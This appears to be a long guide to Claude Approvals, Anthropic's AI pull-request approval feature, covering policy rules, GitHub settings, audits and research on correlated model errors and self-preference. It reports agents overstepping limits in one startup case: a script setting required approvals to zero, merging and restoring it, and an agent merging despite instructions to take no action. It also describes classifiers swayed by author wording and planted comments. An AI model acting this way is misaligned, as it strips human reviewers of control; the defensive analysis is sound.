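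A verdict combines a setting for Claude with a number of seats for people to fill. With `claude: approves`, Claude can post an approving review from the account `claude[bot]`. With `claude: comments`, Claude reports what is missing and leaves every approval to people. With `claude: blocks`, Claude objects to the change, but this stops a merge only if the team has made the Claude Approvals check required on GitHub. The online shop might use `claude: blocks` for a folder of old tax tables that nobody should edit any more.

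Authors with write access to the repository fill one seat without approving anything. Cornelißen gives a line that excludes them:

```yaml
seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
```

Here `count` is the number of people and `from` sets who is eligible. The exclamation mark means "except", so the line requires one human who isn't an author of the pull request. This line is worth looking for first in a colleague's policy, since a plain number and this longer form can look like the same requirement.

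Leaving out the `advisory` part can reduce how much code Claude reviews. ryanvale (2026) explains in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, a post on a Taiwanese site for IT professionals, that if the policy covers every file a pull request changes, automatic Code Reviews usually stop for that pull request unless a matching rule names `claude/code_review`. This happens in observe mode too, so a cautious team could add a policy that approves nothing and lose its automatic reviews. Listing `claude/code_review` under `advisory` keeps the reviews running, but Claude's approval depends on their findings only if the team names the review in a condition.

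Overrides are useful because one rule can't relax another under the strictest-verdict procedure. Suppose the shop requires two people on every file and then adds a rule that lets Claude approve changes to documentation. Both rules apply to a documentation change, and Claude Approvals takes the stricter one, so the new rule has no effect. The shop can either give each rule separate folders or attach the exception to the strict rule as an override. Anthropic's permissive starter policy presumably uses an override. According to Mawer, it lowers the requirement for a change to one seat and lets Claude approve whenever Code Review passes.

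### Conditions that read facts and conditions that read a model's answer

A condition can use facts that GitHub records about a pull request. `pr/diff_lines` is the number of changed lines, `pr/authors` identifies who wrote it, and `pr/base` is the branch it targets. For example, the shop could let Claude approve small changes to its development branch but no changes to the branch it releases software from.

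An author can't get around a condition based on a fact, such as the number of lines changed, by describing the change differently. But these facts can be poor measures of risk, and line counts are especially poor. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, a company's account of how it lets AI approve pull requests, gives the example of a twelve-line database migration that adds an index to a table with fifty million rows. It can lock the table and take the service down. A pull request of 3,000 lines that regenerates a program's connection code from an updated specification carries almost no risk. A size limit would let the migration through and send the regenerated code to a person. Developers can also get under a limit by splitting a large change into several small ones.

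Rewind's answer was an in-house tool, Diff Vader, that labels each pull request as low, medium or high risk based on what its review found. A team that uses Claude Approvals can do something similar with classifiers, which are plain-language questions that a model answers about each pull request. The shop might ask, "Could this change alter how much a customer pays?", which can catch a change to a price calculation in a folder that nobody thought to list. A condition can also use the result of Code Review, written as `claude/code_review = pass`. Classifiers and reviews both run a model, so they can cost money even while the policy is only in observe mode.

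Classifiers are vulnerable because the model reads text that the pull request's author wrote. Anthropic warns that the author's wording can sway the model, and that the policy may then demand less of the pull request than it should. This can happen even when the author is honest. If Claude writes both a change and its description, and the description calls the change a tidy-up of the refund code, the classifier may accept that summary even though one of the changed lines now rounds differently. For paths that matter, Anthropic advises teams to ask for a person "in a rule that reads no classifier".

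Mawer proposes a stricter rule, that classifiers may add reviewers but never remove them. The reason is that wrongly classifying a change as affecting the login system wastes ten minutes of a security colleague's time, while wrongly classifying a change as routine may let a bug reach customers.

The principle is a good default, though it isn't always clear whether a condition removes a reviewer or adds a check. For example, if a rule lets Claude approve changes to test data once Code Review passes, the condition removes a reviewer compared with requiring a colleague's approval, but adds a check compared with letting Claude approve based on the file path alone. A team can decide which comparison matters by asking whether it would accept the rule without the condition. If it would, a wrong answer from the model does little harm. If it wouldn't, the team is relying entirely on the model's answer,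 and Mawer's objection applies in full.

No condition can check CI results, so Claude might approve a pull request while its tests are failing or still running. Only a required check on GitHub will then block the merge. A classifier can't substitute for CI results because it could only estimate from the code whether the tests would pass. This matters most to teams that never made their tests a required check because a colleague always looked at the results before approving. If Claude takes over the approval, the results may go unchecked.

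### Files that always need a person

Claude Approvals requires a person for changes to some files, whatever the team's rules allow. Most of them control how reviews and approvals work:

- the approval policy itself
- the team's classifiers, in `.claude/classifiers/`
- `REVIEW.md` in the repository's top level
- `CODEOWNERS`
- `.gitattributes`, which can make GitHub hide a file's changes from reviewers by default
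- `.gitmodules` and submodule pointers, which bring in code from other repositories
- symlinks, which are entries that only point to another file or folder

The list includes submodule pointers and symlinks because both can get around review rules. A change to a submodule pointer appears in a pull request as one changed line, though it can replace thousands of lines of code, and a symlink can make a file available under a path with looser rules.

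"A person" is still a weak requirement for a file as powerful as the policy. KBY Technologies recommends putting the policy under code-owner review.

The list is also shorter than many teams would expect, and Anthropic tells them, "Don't rely on other files being protected." Mawer notes that it omits `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` (a similar instruction file that other coding agents read), `.mcp.json` (which connects agents to outside tools) and the `.github/` folder. The `/ship` command won't commit changes to `CLAUDE.md` or `.github/`, but if a developer commits them by hand, Claude could approve them under a broad enough rule. Mawer argues that with the permissive starter policy, almost any change to an agent's instructions, a dependency or a CI workflow could merge without anyone but its author looking at it.

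A team can fill the gap with a rule of its own:

```yaml
  - purpose: "A colleague approves agent instructions and CI settings."
    paths: ["**/CLAUDE.md", "**/AGENTS.md", ".mcp.json", ".github/**"]
    verdict:
      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
```

The strictest-verdict procedure helps here because the rule holds however permissive the others are. This matters even when the policy's other rules are narrow. For example, projects can keep a `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder, so a rule that lets Claude approve everything in `docs/` would also cover `docs/CLAUDE.md`.

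### A policy for the online shop

Suppose the shop wants Claude to approve changes to documentation, and also changes to test fixtures (the sample data that its tests use) once Code Review passes. It wants two people on anything to do with billing. Its policy could look like this:

```yaml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Claude may approve documentation."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
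    advisory: [claude/code_review]

  - purpose: "Claude may approve fixtures that pass Code Review."
    paths: ["tests/fixtures/**"]
    if: claude/code_review = pass
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }

  - purpose: "Billing takes two people, and Claude doesn't approve."
    paths: ["billing/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The `if` line is a sketch of what the condition means. Anyone adapting this policy should check Anthropic's policy reference for how to format that line.

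Now suppose the shop has finished its trial and changed `observe` to `enforce`. On GitHub it requires one approval, passing CI and the Claude Approvals check. Three developers with write access open pull requests:

| Changed files | Rules that apply | Can Claude approve? | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs/returns.md` | Documentation | Yes | One, the author |
| `tests/fixtures/customers.json` | Fixtures, if Code Review passes | Yes, after the pass | One, the author |
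| `docs/refunds.md` and `billing/refunds.py` | Documentation and billing | No | Two, including the author |

The change to `docs/returns.md` repairs a broken link. The author fills the only seat, Claude posts an approving review, and GitHub counts that review as the one approval the shop requires. The change can merge once CI passes. Code Review also checks the page, but the rule lists it as advisory, so Claude could approve even if it had found a mistake. If a bot had opened the same pull request, the seat would be empty and a person would have to fill it.

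The second developer adds a customer with no country to the test data, to cover the case the reviewer of the invoice change once asked about. The fixture rule lets Claude approve the change only if Code Review passes. Suppose the review finds that the developer copied a real customer's email address into the file. If that finding prevents a pass, a colleague has to give the approval that GitHub requires. The shop should use a trial pull request to find out which findings prevent a pass, since approving a change with a leaked address is much more serious than approving one with a Nit.

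This rule will help less often than the shop may hope, because developers who change test data usually change the tests as well. No rule here covers `tests/test_customers.py`, and one uncovered file is enough to keep Claude from approving the pull request. Widening the path to `tests/**` would cover that file, but then Claude could approve a change that weakens a test.

In the third pull request, a developer extends the refund period from 30 to 60 days in both the code and the help page. The documentation rule would let Claude approve, but the billing rule is stricter and applies to everything in the pull request, including the help page. The author fills one of the two seats, so the check has a title such as "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)" until one colleague approves.

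The developer could get the help page approved sooner by moving it into a separate pull request. This wouldn't evade the rule, because the billing code would still need two people to approve it. But customers might read about a 60-day refund before the shop's software could grant one, so keeping the two files together is better here.

If by "two people" the shop meant two colleagues as well as the author, it needs the longer form of `seats` with `count: 2`. "Any person" also includes a designer who has never seen the refund code. According to Anthropic's product page, risky changes can wait for people the team names, but GitHub can enforce that without any AI. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a rule, available since November 2025, that requires a set number of approvals from a chosen team for chosen files. The shop could require two approvals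 from its payments team for `billing/**`. Claude isn't a member of that team, so its approval couldn't count, and the requirement would still apply if the policy file contained a mistake.

### What other review tools may do

Several other tools can now approve pull requests, though what limits them differs:

| Tool | What it may do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Approvals | Comment, block, approve | A policy file, with GitHub enforcing any block |
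| GitHub Copilot code review | Comment, approve | Administrators' settings and file paths |
| Dash0 AutoMerge | Comment, approve | The team's rules for AI scores |
| PyTorch GreenLight | Approve | Only for pull requests from maintainers |
| Meta RADAR | Merge | Safety checks, a risk score and an AI review |
| Cursor Bugbot | Comment | Power to approve unconfirmed |

Copilot, the closest rival, bases its approval on its own review of the change, whereas Claude's approval follows the policy and, under a rule like the shop's documentation rule, doesn't depend on any review. GitHub lets administrators control Copilot's approvals for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. Its announcement mentions limits on file paths but no conditions on size, author or risk, so a rule like the shop's billing rule would have to come from GitHub's other settings. However, a developer can't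 turn on Copilot's approvals by merging a file. The approvals are also available on GitHub's individual plans, so small teams can use them without paying for Claude's Team plan.

AutoMerge works more like Claude Approvals. According to *AutoMerge approves your pull requests*, published in November 2026 by Dash0, a company that sells software-monitoring tools, it scores every pull request with AI evaluators and approves those that clear the team's rules. It starts in a dry run, in which it only posts its decision as a comment. The announcement presents it as a tool for approving changes, despite its name.

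PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, bases AI approval more on who wrote the change. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that its GreenLight tool lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers. This makes sense for a public project, where anyone can propose a change and a stranger has more reason to try to steer the AI reviewer. GreenLight is modelled on RADAR, a system inside Meta that goes beyond approving a change and merges it if it passes safety checks, gets a low risk score and passes a review by a language model.

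Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has a review tool called Bugbot, which comments on problems in pull requests. A buyer should ask Cursor whether Bugbot can also approve or block pull requests. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* introduced two of Cursor's newer bots, which work on other stages, in September 2026. Security Reviewer finds and fixes security problems. Rollouts follows a change from the pull request into production, flags anything that has stopped working and acts to restore the service. A team could use Rollouts alongside any tool that approves changes, since it watches for bugs that every reviewer missed.

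## How a change can merge without a second person looking at it

The shop's documentation rule lets a repaired link merge after only its author has looked at it. The shop chose this, but a team can accidentally allow the same for its refund code. The approval policy and GitHub's settings together determine whether a second person has to look, and the person who edits one may never open the other.

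### The cases Anthropic lists

Anthropic's documentation describes several ways this can happen:

| Setting | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Approvals isn't a required check | A change can merge whatever the policy's verdict | Make the check required and enforce the policy |
| `seats: 1` | The author fills the only seat | Exclude authors from the seat |
| `seats: 0` | A bot's change can merge with no person having seen it | Ask for at least one seat |
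| GitHub requires one approval | Claude's approval can be that one | Require approval from code owners who are people |
| `claude: approves` with no condition | Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed | Let Claude approve only if Code Review passes |

Most of these settings matter in combination, so reading only the policy or only the branch protection can give the wrong answer. Suppose the shop lets Claude approve changes in `src/` with one seat, and GitHub requires one approval. A developer who opens a pull request for such a change fills the seat, Claude posts an approving review, and GitHub counts it. If the rule were `claude: comments` instead, the developer would still fill the seat, but GitHub would block the merge until a colleague approved.

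Making the check required has little effect during a trial. As ryanvale points out, the check usually ends with a neutral result in observe mode, and GitHub treats that as a pass. A billing change that a second person hasn't reviewed would therefore pass the required check until the shop switched the policy to `enforce`.

Raising GitHub's required approvals from one to two keeps a person involved only while Claude is the sole bot that can approve. GitHub also counts Copilot's approvals if administrators have turned them on, so the two bots could supply both. Requiring approval from code owners is safer, provided that every path has an owner and all the owners are people, as Anthropic advises in its training material. The GitHub rule that requires approvals from a chosen team would also work, and a company can apply it to all its repositories at once, according to GitHub's *Required reviewer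 rule is now generally available* (2026).

The last case in the table is easy to create by accident. If the shop writes one rule that covers all files, lets Claude approve and doesn't mention Code Review, that rule can both stop the automatic reviews and start the approvals.

The version of a change that merges can also differ from the one a colleague approved. For example, PR Steward might resolve a merge conflict in the invoice change after a colleague has approved it, then push the result. Unless GitHub is set to dismiss approvals when new commits arrive, the old approval still counts, and nobody has to review how PR Steward resolved the conflict. Anthropic's training material tells teams to turn this setting on.

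### How GitHub decides who the author is

According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, people can't approve their own pull requests. But GitHub applies this rule to accounts. In *Who Approved This?*, a study of coding agents at a London startup, Manji (2026) notes that a pull request's author field identifies the account that opened it, not necessarily the person or agent who prepared the change.

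If Claude writes the invoice change and the developer runs `/ship`, GitHub records the developer as the author. Claude then approves the change from its own account, `claude[bot]`. Because the author and approver are different accounts, GitHub can accept the approval, even though Claude both wrote and approved the code.

If `claude[bot]` opened the pull request, GitHub's ban on self-approval should stop the same account from approving it. A team can confirm this with one trial pull request, which will also show whether Claude opens and approves pull requests from the same account. The bot also wouldn't count as one of the approvers the policy requires. Whether the same four lines need a person's approval could therefore depend on which account opened the pull request.

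That person might still be the developer who asked Claude for the change. GitHub would then show an approval from a second account, even though no colleague had reviewed the code. Manji notes that, to prevent this with its own coding agent, GitHub doesn't count the approval of whoever requested the work. GitHub may not do the same for Claude. Having Claude open pull requests under its own name makes the record more accurate, but a team that wants a colleague's review still has to require one.

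### When an agent approves through a person's account

The main finding from Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, is about a problem that no approval policy can detect. Bashi AI, a startup that builds software for credit funds, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel through a single GitHub account. From 3 October 2026, GitHub enforced a rule that every change to the main version had to pass a test run and be approved by an account other than the author's.

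By 16 October, 263 changes had merged under that rule, not counting those from a bot that updates dependencies (packages of outside code that the software uses). All 263 complied. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by a Claude Code session through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on them.

Some of the approvals on those 71 changes passed on a decision Manji had made, while for others Manji had left the decision to the session. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now separate them. The study covers one company with three engineers, and the share elsewhere could be much higher or lower. But it took place before Anthropic released Claude Ship, so a team that has decided against Claude Approvals may already have AI approvals under a colleague's name.

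The same account could also change branch protection. On 29 September, before enforcement became continuous, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions were a weak safeguard. One agent merged two pull requests despite instructions to do research and take no action.

Unprotected branches were another gap. On 14 October a session merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. Six of them no longer had an approval for the version that merged, and their tests started only afterwards. The main branch was still protected, so GitHub dismissed the earlier approval of the combined 1,325-line change, and an engineer approved it again before it merged there. The records can't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its parts.

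GitHub also dismissed old approvals during ordinary work. Between 28 September and 16 October, it dismissed at least one approval on a quarter of the pull requests because somebody had changed the code or updated the branch. One engineer said that approving again took almost no effort when the change itself was the same.

Manji recommends giving agents their own GitHub accounts, listing only people as code owners, requiring a code owner's approval, and letting only people change branch protection. Separate accounts alone aren't enough, because a GitHub account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Anthropic advises keeping code owners' credentials away from agents. If an agent can log in as a code owner, requiring a code owner's approval no longer guarantees that a person approved the change.

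### Mawer's objection to the permissive starter policy

A team can also remove the need for a second person by copying Anthropic's permissive starter policy, under which the author and a passed Code Review are enough to merge a change. Mawer calls the line that allows this the most dangerous line in the new agent. Mawer's warning about agent instructions, dependencies and CI workflows came from applying the policy to a real repository, where almost every change to them could merge without a second person.

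The result measures what the policy permits, not how many of those changes were harmful. It also follows largely from the policy's design, because most files of these kinds are not on the list of files that always need human review. Other repositories would probably give a similar result.

Small changes to these files can have large effects. One new line in a dependency list can bring in a package that nobody on the team has read. A CI workflow determines which tests run, so an edit to it can remove a test from every later pull request. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` influence the code that agents write from then on, and they have become common. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) counted about 70 times as many `AGENTS.md` files in public GitHub repositories in November 2026 as in August 2025.

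Sharma also warns that nothing forces agents to follow these files. Agents may therefore ignore a bad instruction, but a team can't rely on them to obey a good one, such as "never merge".

Requiring a colleague to approve changes to instruction files should take little of a team's time. Koyejo (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, examined 441 repositories and found that teams never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first committing them. Dependencies change much more often, so requiring approval for those changes would take more time.

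The starter policy is easier to defend when colleagues approve most changes without reading them, because a passed Code Review is then a stricter condition than the one the team has now. The policy also keeps a person involved when a bot opens the pull request. Mawer accepts that AI approval can save hours now spent on typo fixes. In the Claude Code team's own figures, which Mawer cites, merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share later reverted fell by over 40%.

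Other companies also report good results. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of pull requests merge with no human reviewer. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests at the software company Customer.io.

These figures show that AI approval can work for some changes at companies that have prepared for it. They are weaker evidence that a new team should be given a policy that covers nearly everything. For the Claude Code team, approval is only one of several layers of protection. Rewind had a person go through each repository to decide which paths its tool should never approve and what size limits to set. A team that likes the starter policy should review its own repositories the same way before enforcing it, and should at least add a rule that requires a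 colleague to review changes to dependencies, CI workflows and agent instructions.

### A change that Mawer's rule handles badly

An author's text can influence a classifier's answer, so for important paths Anthropic advises teams to require a human reviewer through a rule that doesn't use a classifier. Mawer's rule for every path is that classifiers may add reviewers but never remove them. This rules out the starter policy, because Mawer treats a passed Code Review as a classifier's answer. Mawer would let Claude approve changes only on narrow, low-risk paths, under conditions based on facts about the change.

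Suppose a developer at the shop corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in `src/checkout.py`. Comments don't run, so the correction can't affect a customer. Another developer changes one line in the same file and doubles the delivery charge. The two pull requests have the same path, size and target branch, and could have the same author, so the facts GitHub records can't distinguish them. A model could probably tell them apart at once, but under Mawer's rule its answer can't exempt the spelling correction from review, so a colleague has to approve both.

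The shop might then let Claude approve any change of fewer than five lines. That condition would follow Mawer's rule exactly, but it would also let Claude approve the new delivery charge. Here a classifier would be safer than relying on the facts, even though it would sometimes be wrong. The shop can't use an automatic test that recognises comments either, because a policy condition can't use CI results.

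How much time the rule takes depends on how many such changes a team makes. At ten minutes each, five spelling corrections a month would take less than an hour of colleagues' time, which a small team can accept, but 500 would take more than 80 hours.

By contrast, *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, a web-hosting company, lets a classifier decide which changes skip human review. Vercel agrees with Mawer that a missed risk does far more harm than a false alarm, so it measured the classifier, which rates 92% of security changes and 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk, but only 0.4% of documentation changes. Some of the security changes not rated high risk, about 8%, will be harmless, but a team can't know how many without checking them. Engineers at Vercel can report a wrong rating, and the company adds confirmed errors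 to its tests of the classifier.

Mawer's rule is the better starting point for a team without such measurements. A team with thousands of changes and a record of its classifier's mistakes has reason to relax the rule, starting where mistakes are easy to undo. In billing code, the team should still have a colleague review every change, even spelling corrections.

### How to audit a repository

An audit should cover past merges as well as current settings, because the settings may have changed. For every merged pull request, Manji checked whether another account had approved the exact version that merged and whether the required tests had passed on that version before the merge. Checking 786 pull requests took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough for a script to repeat the audit regularly.

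- **Policy:** List every rule with `claude: approves`. Note whether the author can fill the seat, whether Code Review has to pass, and whether the paths include dependencies, CI workflows or agent instructions.
- **Control of the policy:** Find out who can merge a change to `.claude/approvals.yml`.
- **Required checks:** Confirm that GitHub requires both CI and Claude Approvals, and that the policy is in `enforce` mode.
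- **People:** Confirm that every path has a code owner, that all the owners are people, and that GitHub requires their approval.
- **Later changes:** Confirm that new commits dismiss earlier approvals.
- **Exceptions:** Find out who can bypass or edit branch protection, and which branches it doesn't cover.
- **Accounts:** List the GitHub accounts that agents can use, and remove their access to any that belong to a code owner or administrator.
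- **Recent merges:** Take the last 50 and see whose approval each one relied on. Ask those people whether they made the decision themselves.
- **Trial:** Open one harmless pull request from a developer's account and another from a bot's, and see whether GitHub would let either merge before a colleague has looked.

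## Whether Claude can check code that Claude wrote

Once a team knows which changes can merge on Claude's approval, it has to decide how much to trust that approval when Claude also wrote the code. Claude does find bugs in its own work, but a second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI models often make the same mistakes, so switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect.

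### What a second check adds

Suppose Claude writes the shop's invoice change and makes a mistake in it. The shop could look for the mistake in several ways:

| Second check | What it has in common with the session that wrote the code |
|---|---|
| Claude, in the same session | Training, the request and the whole conversation |
| Claude, in a fresh context | Training, and usually some account of the request |
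| Another company's model | Much of the same public training data, and usually some account of the request |
| A colleague | Perhaps the request |
| A test that runs the code | Whatever the test's author assumed |

The last row depends on who wrote the test. If Claude misunderstood the request and then wrote both the code and the test, the test will pass.

The effect of shared errors can be calculated. Say one checker misses a share *a* of all bugs and another misses a share *b*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss bugs independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share of bugs that both miss is then:

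*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second adds the bugs that both miss because they have trouble with the same cases. If each checker misses 20% of bugs, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. Out of 1,000 bugs, the first checker misses 200, and the second helps as follows:

| Correlation | Bugs both miss | Of the first checker's 200 misses, the second catches |
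|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 160 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80 |
| 1 | 20% | None |

A reviewer's overall success rate can therefore be misleading. With a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that catches 80% of all bugs catches only 40% of those the first checker missed. The bugs in a pull request are those its author missed, so 40% is closer to what a team gets when the author and reviewer tend to miss the same bugs.

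The second checker's skill matters as well as its independence. If the first checker misses 20% of bugs and the second misses only 10%, then 8% of bugs get past both, even when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Replacing the second checker with an independent one that misses half of all bugs would let 10% through.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

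After the researchers controlled for accuracy and other traits, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, though only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had built them.

The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the correlation in the formula depends on how often they are wrong together. The 60% still matters for review, because a reviewer that works out what the code should do and reaches the author's wrong answer won't see an error. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the others, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

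Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested such marking more directly. They had nine models judge 39 others' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They also measured how similar each pair of models was, beyond the agreement their accuracy alone would produce. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

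Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Suppose two models get better until each misses only 10% of bugs, but the correlation between their misses rises to 0.8. About 8% of bugs get past both models, which is better than the 12% in the earlier example. But the second model catches fewer than two extra bugs in every 100, down from eight.

Unlike those two studies, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) was about code. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. This time coding agents wrote it, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed an initial screening. At least two versions failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared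 with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The shop's request is also ambiguous, because "the customer's own format" could mean the format used in the customer's country or the one the customer chose in their account settings. The person who asked for the change would know which was meant, but if Claude wrongly assumes the first, a reviewer that reads the same request may make the same mistake and approve the code.

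Different versions were still useful, because taking the majority answer from groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The human programmers in the 1986 experiment also failed together more often than chance would predict. A colleague's review is better than Claude's only where the colleague knows something Claude doesn't or makes different mistakes. None of these experiments had people and Claude look for the same bugs.

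### Whether Claude goes easy on its own code

Shared errors would be a problem even if Claude judged all code by the same standard. A separate worry is self-preference, models' tendency to rate their own output above that of people or other models. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested this by having models choose between two solutions to short programming problems without being told who wrote them. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Haiku's solution about 64% of the time.

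Much of that gap came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring (a description of what the code does, written inside it), Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. After the researchers removed such style differences, no significant preference remained. The result doesn't transfer exactly to code review, where a reviewer judges one change instead of choosing between two. But it suggests that reviewers can rate neat, well-described code too highly, whoever wrote it.

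The conversation in which Claude judges its code seems to matter more. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research programme MATS and Anthropic, tested ten models from several companies. In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and then rated how likely each fix was to be correct. They gave some ratings in the conversation where they had written the fix, and others in a new conversation where a user presented it.

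When the model rated its fix in a new conversation, its ratings separated working fixes from failing ones with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated its fix later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 in the same reply. The models mainly overrated fixes that didn't work.

In another experiment, the researchers planted code comments telling the model to write something insecure. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting change when it reviewed the change as its own earlier work. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code didn't cause the bias, so Claude's name on a pull request shouldn't by itself make Code Review more lenient.

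Code Review runs separately from the session in which Claude wrote the change, which should avoid most of this bias. The bias is more likely in the developer's own session, because during `/ship` Claude may judge the findings in the same conversation where it wrote the code.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) gives some reassurance that models can fairly judge corrections to their own work. It offered models from four families a correction to a draft they had just written, after a program had confirmed that the correction was an improvement. The models were no more reluctant to accept it than a fresh model that hadn't seen the draft being written. But the drafts were answers to written instructions, not code, and no program confirms a review finding before Claude judges it. Models may be fair about a correction that is plainly right and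 still be too generous when they have to work out for themselves whether their code is wrong. A developer who wants to avoid this risk can have Claude assess the findings in a new session.

### Whether fresh contexts and other models find different bugs

Anthropic can respond to the worry about shared errors by pointing to Code Review's fresh context, specialised agents and adversarial verification, each of which could make the reviewer's errors less like the author's. The evidence is strongest for a fresh context, but even that evidence is mixed. Khullar and colleagues showed that a fresh context makes a model judge a given change more accurately, but this finding does not establish whether it also helps the model notice different bugs.

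*Cross-Context Review* (Song, March 2026) found that a review in a new session beat a repeated review in the old one, and argued for fresh contexts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reported a larger experiment on the same material. It used 30 pieces of work that Claude had written, a mixture of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them in 900 sessions.

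The new analysis weakened the case for reviewing work in a fresh session. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the work, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. The difference isn't significant. Only a second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%.

Song also compared which errors each review found. Of all the errors found by two fresh Claude reviews, 52% were found by both. The overlap between a fresh review and one from the original session was 60%, so starting afresh didn't seem to lead Claude to different errors. The overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46%.

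A fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If those misses had been independent, the two would have missed about 54 errors in common. They missed 65 in common, which gives a real value of about 0.3 for the correlation in the formula.

There are several reasons not to read this as proof that a different model is better:

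- GPT-5.4 may simply have been the stronger reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't significant.
- Claude's results varied a lot. Its three rounds of fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the outcome depends on which rounds are paired.
- Claude did best on code, scoring 40.7% against GPT-5.4's 37.2%. GPT-5.4's advantage was in the tutorials.
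- A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

The errors may also have made Claude look better at checking its own code than it is. According to Song's logs, Claude planted them on purpose, so they were errors it could recognise. The bugs that matter in Claude's own code are those it thought were correct.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that models made by accident. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 each solved 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, without running them, and returned a final version. The study used hidden tests to determine which solutions worked.

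| Author | Reviewer | Failing before review | Fixed | Broken | Working after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 10 | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 10 | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |
| Codex | Claude | 33 | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 33 | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failures but only 3 of its own 10. Codex also repaired only 3 of Claude's 10, so those problems may have been very hard, rather than Claude being blind to its own mistakes. Ten failures are too few to tell, but they are a reason not to assume that another company's model will catch mistakes that Claude misses.

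The broken solutions matter more for PR Steward than for Code Review, which doesn't edit code. But PR Steward can see whether CI passes after its edit, which the reviewers in this experiment couldn't do.

A team choosing a second AI reviewer should therefore look for one that is both different from Claude and about as good. In Song's experiment, the cheapest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0% when given the same information as the original session, lower than Claude in either kind of session. A test, unlike a second model, can be simple and still catch something Claude misread. If a colleague writes down three customers and the exact date each should see on an invoice, code that produces the wrong format will fail, however convincing it looks. The test covers only those three cases.

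There is less evidence for specialised reviewers and adversarial verification. Song gave Claude a reviewer's role in a new session, along with the original request, and it scored 23.8%, which was lower than a plain fresh review, but not significantly. This setup is very different from a team of agents that each look for one kind of bug. Song also describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see the conclusions of earlier ones and simply agreed with them. A verification step could have the same problem, since a verifier has to see the finding it is checking.

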